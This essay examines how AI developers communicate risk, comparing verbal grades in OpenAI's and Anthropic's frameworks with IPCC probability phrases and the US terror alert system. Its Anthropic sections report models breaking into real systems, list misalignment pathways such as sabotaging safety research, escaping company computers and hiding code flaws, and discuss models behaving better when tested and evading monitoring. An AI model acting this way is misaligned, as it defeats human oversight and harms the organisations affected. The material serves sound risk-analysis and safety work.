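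For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois. Each read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and gave the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the panel's table. A third saw the panel's numerical range printed beside each probability phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

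| Phrase | The panel's meaning | Median answer, no range beside the phrase | Median answer, range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the printed range, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Readers also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70 percent in a passage about past temperatures, where the authors almost certainly meant a higher probability.

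The printed ranges reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the panel's definitions from 53 to 41 percent, but the median answer for "very unlikely" was still 17 percent even with the correct range on the screen. The separate table helped less. Of the ranges readers gave for the four phrases, 6 percent lay entirely within the panel's ranges when readers saw no table, compared with 13.5 percent when they could open it. A developer that defines "low" in a glossary at the back of a long document should probably expect similar results.

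Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative (for example, that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent), which may have made the task harder than necessary. But answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase, so the double negatives probably don't explain the result.

The finding has held up in larger and more varied groups. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found the same pull towards the middle in a survey of the American public. People's interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but putting numbers beside the words helped regardless of those views. This is encouraging for AI, where readers also start with strong opinions.

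A later study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the phrases as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent. Printing the range beside the most extreme phrases doubled the share of readers who understood them as the panel intended. It also made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters for phrases that have to be translated. Chinese readers, for example, depart further from the panel's definitions than British readers do.

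Part of the trouble is that the panel defines "very likely" and "very unlikely" much more narrowly than people ordinarily use them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues instead built ranges from what American respondents said the phrases meant to them. About 40 percent of answers from Australia and Britain agreed with these ranges, compared with 26 percent for the panel's.

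Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that vague phrases have advantages over numbers, since they let experts who disagree sign the same sentence and avoid suggesting that anyone knows the probability exactly. But they suspected that readers' interpretations varied more than the experts' views. They recommended printing a range with each phrase, its width reflecting the actual uncertainty, so that one "likely" might mean 66 to 85 percent and another 80 to 90 percent. Readers in the experiment gave narrower answers when the printed range was narrower. The other main recommendation was to define the event precisely, because people can agree on what "very unlikely" means and still disagree about what counts as a "large" change.

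AI risk ratings are harder to interpret than climate phrases. "Very unlikely" describes only a probability, whereas "low risk" combines probability with severity, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed. The probabilities are also much smaller. The climate panel's most extreme phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", which the 2009 experiment didn't test, covers everything below 1 percent. It would apply to both a 1 in 200 chance of a pandemic and a 1 in 2 million chance, though a government should respond to them very differently. Ordinary language has few words to distinguish such small probabilities, so a developer that means 1 in 2 million has to give the number.

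### OpenAI's four grades

A developer can define each risk grade in words instead of calculating likelihood and severity. The scorecard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four grades, low, medium, high and critical, for each of four hazards: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In cybersecurity, a model was medium if it made attackers substantially more productive at key tasks, perhaps by more than halving the time they took. In persuasion, a critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI called these grades risk levels, but the definitions describe what a model can do and don't give the probability that anyone would be harmed. OpenAI also described its estimates of where the levels lay as speculative.

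OpenAI's scorecard gave each hazard one grade before safeguards and another after them. The highest grade after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release a model or develop it further. Release required that grade to be medium or lower, and further development required it to be high or lower. OpenAI expected the range of grades to help it act early on growing threats and choose suitable safeguards.

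In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium risk levels from its Preparedness Framework and kept only High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described these as two clear thresholds tied to specific operational commitments. The reasoning makes sense for OpenAI's own decisions, because it could release a model rated either Low or Medium, and merging the two removed no information that its release rule used.

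Other readers did lose something, as the definitions for biology show:

| What the model can do | 2023 grade | 2025 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Offer about as much help as textbooks and search engines | Low | Below High |
| Help existing experts create a known threat | Medium | Below High |
| Help an expert develop a new threat that is not highly dangerous | High | Below High |
| Help people with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
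| Help anyone at all create a known threat | Critical | High |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |

Under the 2025 framework, a government can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium before it reaches High. The definitions of the remaining grades also changed. On a literal reading, two of the abilities in the table dropped a grade. In cybersecurity, one route to Critical had required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires it to do so in "many" well-defended critical systems. A Critical rating from 2026 would therefore reflect a different standard from the 2023 definition.

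The shared vocabulary immediately caused confusion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Both statements have a basis in the documents, but the 2023 limit applied to the grade after safeguards, while High in 2025 describes OpenAI's view of a model's ability before safeguards. Under either version, OpenAI could have released a very capable model with good enough safeguards, so the change was smaller than the contrast between "medium" and "high" suggests.

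Readers also lost the grade after safeguards, which had quickly shown them how much the protections were supposed to help. That grade was less useful than it looked, because OpenAI planned to produce it by running the same dangerous capability evaluations on the protected model. AI Lab Watch called this approach deeply confused, because safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, and what matters is whether a determined user can get around them. A model could have received a reassuring grade just by refusing to answer. OpenAI now assesses safeguards in separate reports, which is a better method, though it doesn't produce a pair of grades to compare.

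OpenAI removed the persuasion row and said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. AI Lab Watch thought this was right, though it still had some worry about manipulation and deception. But readers could no longer use a grade to track whether models were becoming more persuasive. The 2023 framework had also promised that independent outsiders would audit the scorecard. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI ignored that promise, and the new version requires outside review only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

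### The colour-coded terror alert

The United States used public risk levels on a much larger scale from 2002 to 2011. The Homeland Security Advisory System, created after the September 11 attacks, had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red).

In *Color Bind*, Shapiro and Cohen (2007) traced the problems of the US colour-coded terrorism alert system partly to the scale itself. The presidential directive that set up the system defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, and didn't specify what made a risk "high" or "severe". When the government asked for comments in 2002, the American Psychological Association objected to combining the two and suggested that a colour could instead stand for something like a "low probability of a high-severity event". The government kept the combined scale.

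People knew the colours but seldom acted on them. In a March 2003 poll, 73 percent of Americans could name the current level. Polls from around that time found that 57 percent thought the system gave useful information, but only 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of an alert. Most people probably had little they could change. On November 2, 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page listed the national threat level as yellow and the level for all flights as orange. It advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit and a plan, stay vigilant, and report anything suspicious, which would have been sensible advice at any level.

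Officials had similar complaints. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, drew on questionnaires sent to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories. They generally replied that they had not received specific threat information or guidance on what to do, which made it harder to choose protective measures. Most federal agencies already kept security at a heightened level whatever the colour, so an orange alert changed little for them.

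Trust in the system declined too. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the government lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange when the war began instead of going to red, which would have meant closing public facilities. The colour therefore reflected a plan for later announcements as well as the current threat. By August 2004, 40 percent of Americans believed that increases in the level were at least partly political. Police in Phoenix put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones.

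A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that it had worked reasonably well for governments and emergency services but had been poor at giving the public useful and credible information (Homeland Security Advisory Council, *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009). Members split evenly on whether to keep the colours. All agreed that, if the colours stayed, the system needed substantial reform, and that alerts should be aimed at particular places or industries and include steps people could take.

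The task force also found that the level went up more easily than it came down, according to its findings as reprinted by Security Debrief. An official who lowers the level just before an attack will face far more blame than one who leaves it too high for a year. The task force therefore proposed that any raised level return to normal within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. But when the department scrapped the colours in April 2011, The Washington Times (2011) reported that they had been stuck at yellow for the country and orange for aviation for nearly five years.

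The replacement still has grades, but only two, "elevated" and "imminent", and the government issues one only as part of a notice about a specific or credible threat. According to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each notice summarises the threat, describes what the government is doing and what people can do to protect themselves, and has an end date. An AI developer could fairly easily add an end date to its own ratings. A rating of "low" given in March reflects the attacks and tools known at the time, so readers would benefit from knowing when the developer intends to check it again.

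### Grades tied to prepared actions

The terror alert helped institutions more than its reputation suggests. The task force called the planning behind it a significant success, because thousands of police forces, fire departments, local governments and companies had decided in advance what to do at each level. Shapiro and Cohen, who judged the system a failure overall, also found that it had gradually given federal, state and local officials a common language for discussing warnings.

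A grade works best when it refers to a plan that people have already agreed on. In France's Vigipirate system, as Shapiro and Cohen described it in 2007, each of the four levels required particular security measures, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags or adding checks at government buildings. People therefore didn't have to work out for themselves how worried a given level should make them. Shapiro and Cohen proposed a similar system for the United States, in which the federal government would negotiate the measures for each level beforehand with industry and local governments. They expected the negotiations themselves to build trust.

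OpenAI's High and Critical resemble the French levels more than the American ones, since each comes with required safeguards. Linking levels to safeguards probably saves time in an emergency. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it announced tighter security the next day. If its staff had started with only a new probability estimate, they would first have had to agree on how high a probability called for action.

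However, these scales can't distinguish between models that have reached the top grade. OpenAI's highest grade is Critical, and on September 1, after further testing, the company announced that Astra had reached it in cybersecurity. A successor that could break into ten times as many well-defended systems would get the same grade and trigger the same commitments, unless OpenAI adds another level or publishes more than the grade.

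## A published rating and its outside reviews: Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published the first risk report under its new policy, which had replaced fixed standards with a promise to explain the company's risks in public. The report rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from all of Anthropic's models together, taking its safeguards into account. Most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

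| Kind of risk | What could go wrong | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model working inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research | AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI systems with dangerous goals | "Very low" |
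| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources gain access to such weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A better-resourced group makes a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The table gives no probability for any of these phrases. "Very low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, over a year or over a model's lifetime. It is also unclear how much higher a risk has to be to count as "very low but not negligible" rather than "very low".

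The size of the harm is only a little clearer. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms AI might do, such as threatening human existence or destabilising global systems. For sabotage, it has in mind something like a 50 percent increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The description of the threat doesn't give a starting likelihood, so the increase could be from 2 percent to 3 percent or from 0.02 percent to 0.03 percent.

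Anthropic also set out to assess each risk in two ways, as the marginal risk compared with other developers' systems and as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two assessments could be very different, but the table has one phrase for each risk and doesn't show which assessment it refers to. A sentence below the table then calls all four risks "low", omitting the table's distinctions.

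### "Very low" for stronger models

Anthropic had used almost the same words the previous autumn, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Opus 4.6 was more capable than those models but received the same grade.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The second half is more useful, since it at least gives the direction of change. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. But the model was also much more capable, worked with less supervision, and was better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and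 security, which it considered tolerable for a model of this ability but not for more capable ones.

The update estimated the risk in two parts: how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. For the first part, Anthropic had reasoned that its earlier models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals, so a similar successor probably had none either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step up from Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been from their predecessors.

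The April grade also covered less than the February one. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the sabotage threat and assessed eight pathways to harm. In April, it excluded innocent mistakes and assessed six pathways. It left out those that depended on outside use because only a small group of customers had the model. These choices were reasonable for a report on one restricted model, but they mean that the two "very low" grades cover different sets of harms.

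The executive summary of the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, about two weeks after the launch (Anthropic, 2026). Such a mistake is easy to make and hard to spot when two grades differ only by the word "very".

### Why "very low" became "low"

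The second risk report came out on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. In it, Anthropic renamed the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised its grade to "low".

The report divides this risk into parts and argues for each one separately. In simplified form, the calculation for any type of misalignment is:

risk = probability that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

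For misalignment that Anthropic knows about, the first factor is 1, so the argument concerns the other two. Unknown misalignment could be "context-dependent", appearing only in certain situations, or "pervasive", affecting the model's behaviour generally. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists.

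Breaking the risk down like this helps critics, who can accept one factor and dispute another. But Anthropic gives the factors in words too, and multiplying them compounds the vagueness. Using the words in their ordinary senses, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1 percent chance of a severe problem and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70 percent chance that safeguards contain it. The chance of a severe problem that safeguards don't contain is then 0.3 percent. Another reader, also using the words in their ordinary senses, might choose 10 percent and 55 percent, which gives 4.5 percent, fifteen times as much.

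The "very unlikely" comes from four weaker arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and the company's alignment tests. Anthropic thinks two of these make severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts at 50 percent, and each stronger argument alone would lower that to 20 percent and each weaker one to 35 percent. Four independent arguments would lower it to just under 2 percent. If all four rest on the same assumption, the reader should end up at about 20 percent. Some overlap seems likely, since a model that was good at hiding its goals could undermine both the record of earlier models and the alignment tests. This makes Anthropic's separate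 claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities especially important.

The report also considers particular ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe. It assesses eight pathways, as the February report did. The February list was:

- holding back effort across many pieces of safety research
- sabotaging particular safety research projects
- hiding flaws in code that a future misaligned model could use
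- corrupting the training data of future models
- escaping from the company's computers and operating independently
- running inside the company without authorisation for a long time
- sabotaging research at other large AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments.

A list like this lets Anthropic match safeguards to dangers. Protections against model theft might stop a model from escaping, but they wouldn't stop it from doing half-hearted safety research. The overall rating still depends on how likely the pathways are to occur together and whether the list is complete. Anthropic argues separately that its threat modelling is sufficient and that the risk from misalignment someone creates on purpose is low.

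According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised the grade to reflect greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not because of any of these arguments. The company wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Two weeks earlier, it had revealed three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

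It may sound contradictory to say that the arguments support "very low" and then choose "low", but it can be correct. Suppose a company calls a yearly risk "very low" if it is below 1 in 1,000 and "low" if it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Its argument puts the risk at 1 in 2,000. After some worrying incidents, the company can't find a mistake in the argument, but it now sees a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 50. The overall probability is

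0.9 × 1/2,000 + 0.1 × 1/50 ≈ 1/400

and the company should change its grade to "low".

A second company with a solid argument that its risk is 1 in 400 would get the same grade. As with models A and B, which had the same expected harm, only one of the two companies would gain much from further checking, and a reader who sees only "low" can't tell which one.

In February, Anthropic called the risk from novel weapons "low" and mentioned the substantial uncertainty separately. It could have done the same in August by describing misalignment risk as "very low if our arguments hold, but we are less sure that they do".

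Some people would revise the estimate itself because of the incidents, as well as the uncertainty around it, since real break-ins are evidence about how models behave when they pursue a task. Staff at Anthropic apparently disagreed about this. The company had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review a draft of the report. The model wrote that the decision to raise the grade "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". A model reviewing an assessment of itself has a conflict of interest, as Mythos 5 acknowledged, and it spent only 24 minutes on the task. Still, The Next Web reported that Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them.

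### Eleven months without filters

The August report also changed one of February's grades in hindsight. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its filters against help with biological weapons, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that reviewers would normally see.

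Once Anthropic discovered the gap, it used another Claude model to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The search marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

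Anthropic nevertheless now rates the February risk from known weapons as "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in the original report. A risk can be higher than estimated even if it never causes harm. In February, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of danger, so its estimate couldn't have included them.

The sabotage grade also rested on incomplete evidence. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in which a model had broken into an outside system. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 test records, had missed it. Anthropic then ran a much wider search that started with 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

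Both discoveries concern how well Anthropic knew its own operations, which no amount of model testing would have revealed. Anthropic rightly wrote of the filters that finding one such gap made other, unknown ones more likely. A rating should allow for mistakes of this kind before anyone finds them, and a developer's record of past surprises is one of the few guides to how large that allowance should be. After these two discoveries, a "very low" rating from Anthropic deserves somewhat less confidence than it did in February.

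However, outsiders can make this criticism only because Anthropic published the facts. It disclosed a second failure on the same platforms, in which contractors gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed in this way for about two weeks without biological filters. The Next Web pointed out that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that he at first doubted the reports would be worthwhile, but came to think they revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. He also objected that Anthropic's conclusions tended to stay the same however much it conceded. A company that published only a grade would have avoided most of this criticism, and it would be a pity if other developers concluded that disclosing less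 is safer.

### How the press reported one word

Most news coverage of the 186-page August report led with the change from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change accurately and attributed it to the cybersecurity incidents. But six months earlier, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) had described the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "low, but not negligible", where Anthropic had written "very low but not negligible". Someone who relied on Axios would therefore have already thought the risk was "low" when they read in August that it had risen to that level.

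SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explained the old grade as a "very low" chance that the models would cause such situations, and described the misalignment category as "smaller hazards" than biological weapons. But Anthropic was grading the risk of catastrophe, which depends on the size of the harm as well as the chance of an incident. The February report had put the possible impact of sabotage "in range of the very top risks". Models had already tampered with real systems by August, so the chance of some incident was clearly not very low, and the grade makes sense only for incidents that could lead to something far worse.

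The mistake spread to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), which summarised the SiliconANGLE article and repeated the phrase "smaller hazards". Both outlets also dated Anthropic's July disclosure of the break-ins to June. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), added that Anthropic was withholding an internal model called Model 2 because of these concerns. Axios and The Next Web reported only that the company had no plans to release it.

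*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, reported the revised grade for known weapons, which most coverage missed. But it also said that the risk from automated research "stays at 'low'", although February's table had graded it "very low". The mistake is understandable, because the sentence below that table described every risk as "low".

Journalists can't explain a distinction that the source leaves vague. If Anthropic had published a probability range and a definition of the harm, some reporters would still have got it wrong, but readers could have compared the February and August figures. Few headlines have room to explain that the grade rose because of doubt, while the arguments stayed the same.

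### METR's four reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's assessments four times in 2026 and accepted the overall judgement of low risk each time, but it was much less satisfied with the evidence.

| METR's review | What it covered | Anthropic's grade | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed |
| May | Automated research, February report | "Very low" | The report didn't adequately support the grade |
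| October | Misalignment, August report | "Low" | The risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November | Automated research, August report | "Low" | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

(METR also assessed Anthropic alongside Google, Meta and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).)

For the March review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's separate February 11 report on Opus 4.6, and then a revised version from March 3. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages missing from the public version. METR was concerned that a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in tests than elsewhere, which would make the alignment results less reassuring, and it wanted a deeper analysis of this possibility.

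The May review dealt with a much thinner argument. In the February risk report, sabotage took up about 45 pages and automated research about five, yet automated research got the more reassuring grade, without the "but not negligible" in the sabotage rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't adequately support this. METR had other evidence, including its own measurements of the length of tasks the models could complete and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from the earlier review. A member of the public with only the report would have had less reason to believe the conclusion. In response, Anthropic prepared changes to the public text, which METR also reviewed.

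Poor support for a grade matters even when the grade is right, partly because people also need to trust the next grade, and they can't check either one against the outcome. Catastrophes are rare, so a company with bad methods could publish "very low" for years and seem to be right every time.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess agreed with the "low" rating. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

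A low risk rating, like a clean test result, is little evidence of safety if the methods behind it would usually miss a high risk. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's risk is high, and the company would publish "low" 95 percent of the time if its risk was low. Reading "low" should lower that estimate to about 1 percent if the company's methods would catch a high risk nine times in ten, but only to 9.5 percent if they would catch it one time in ten.

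Jurkovic and colleagues described the October review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR had much better access for the November review. Over about eleven weeks, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

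Anthropic expected automated research to start becoming a concern once AI had doubled the pace of progress. In the public version of its August report, it said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, but admitted it was less confident than before. It expressed more doubt in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

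If an estimate of 1.97 has a wide margin of error, the true value is nearly as likely to be above two as below it, unless there is some reason to think the errors run in one direction. In METR's later analysis, most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. So "not yet" reported nearly even odds as a negative answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

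The two halves of METR's November verdict are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, leaving time to prepare. A reader who learns only that the risk is "low" misses the more urgent finding that the time to prepare may already have begun.

### How long a reason lasts

The October and November reviews also show why the reason for a grade matters as much as the grade. A model could pose little risk because it behaves well, because safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or because it isn't capable enough to do much. Good behaviour is a reason for confidence until the company trains a new model or the old one is used in a situation unlike its tests. Safeguards work as long as people keep them running, which Anthropic failed to do on its contractor platforms for eleven months. Lack of ability stops being a reason for confidence once developers build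 a sufficiently capable model, which they are spending enormous sums to do.

METR's agreement with "low" in October rested mainly on the last of these reasons. The August report covered models up to July 15. By September 23, METR had tested an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2. That model improved on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't necessarily make it better at carrying out and concealing sabotage. But a reader who saw METR's agreement on October 20 and applied it to the newest model would have been relying on a judgement about older models.

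A company that relies on its model being "not capable enough" can't assume it will know when that stops being true. METR had run out of hard tasks for Mythos 5 in June, and by August Anthropic's clearest tests of automated research had stopped registering improvements. As models become too capable for the tests, the claim becomes harder to show and less likely to be true.

Anthropic could deal with part of this by putting the main reason next to the grade. The August rating for misalignment might have been "low for models up to July 15, mainly because they can't reliably carry out and hide complex sabotage". Readers would then know which new test result should make them doubt the rating. Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the company's assessment, so its staff have already done some of this thinking.

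## Reporting risk as a probability distribution

A developer could give the chance of each size of harm, and say how wrong those chances might be, instead of calling a risk "low". Engineers have described the risks of nuclear power this way since the 1970s, but serious attempts for AI date only from 2025. Some safety frameworks contain numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, and that xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither number is a probability, so readers can't learn from them how likely such harm is.

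### From steps to a curve

Analysts usually begin by splitting a threat model into parts they can estimate separately. In the simplest version, the expected harm in a year is

attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success.

The chance of success is often a product too. If an attacker has to break into a network, take control of it and then lock its files, analysts estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones worked, and multiply the estimates. If there are several ways in and any one is enough, they calculate the chance that at least one works.

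Past incidents can supply the number of attempts and the usual damage, and tests or trials can supply some of the success rates. Experts have to guess the rest. Since nobody knows these values exactly, the analyst gives each one a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value from every range, multiplies them and records the result, many thousands of times. This avoids the mistake of multiplying all the worst cases together. If each of three independent factors has a 5 percent chance of being above its range, all three will be above it in only about one run in 8,000.

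Suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack. Analysts think an AI model would add 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success, but the increase could be as small as 0.01 points or as large as 1 point.

| Added chance per attempt | Weight | Added attacks per year | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25% | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 |

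The central estimate is 0.01 added attacks a year, or one a century. The mean is 0.03, or one every 33 years, and 83 percent of it comes from the top quarter of the distribution. An analyst who reported "most likely one a century" would be correct but omit most of the expected harm.

An exceedance curve also needs the size of the harm. Suppose that every successful attack kills at least 10 people, one in ten kills at least 1,000, and one in a hundred kills at least 100,000. The chance of at least one added attack of each size in a year is then roughly:

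| Deaths | If the model adds 0.01% | If it adds 0.1% | If it adds 1% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| At least 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Each column becomes a falling line on a graph with deaths along the bottom and probability up the side. Analysts usually mark both scales in tenfold steps, because on an ordinary scale the probabilities of rare disasters would be too close to zero to see.

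### Chance and ignorance

Each line slopes because of chance. Even someone who knew that the model added exactly 0.1 points couldn't know whether this year's attacks would fail, or how many people a successful one would kill. There are three lines because nobody knows which of the three values is right. Kaplan and Garrick recommended drawing the whole family of curves, and analysts sometimes draw a shaded band instead.

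The weighted average combines chance and ignorance into one line, which is enough for someone who must decide today. Someone who could fund research needs to see the lines separately, because research can reduce ignorance but can't show whether this year's attackers will be lucky. For example, if a laboratory trial ruled out the 1-point case, the mean would fall from 0.03 to 0.007 added attacks a year, although the central estimate would still be 0.01.

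A probability also needs a defined event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm from a single interaction with an AI system can be low while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion per conversation and people have a billion conversations a year, the yearly chance is nearly 10 percent. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, so a published curve should state the period it covers. It should also state the kind of release, because risk depends on who can use the model.

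### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

No historical record links scores on AI tests to real attacks, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the link. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for creating and installing malware, one step of an attack on a large company. They told cybersecurity experts to assume that a criminal group without AI would succeed at this step 25 percent of the time, a figure from professional forecasters.

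The experts then looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest puzzle and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. Their estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the whole set.

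Only seven experts answered every question. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, and the researchers discarded answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question. The pilot shows that experts can follow the procedure, but it is very weak evidence about how much the models helped criminals.

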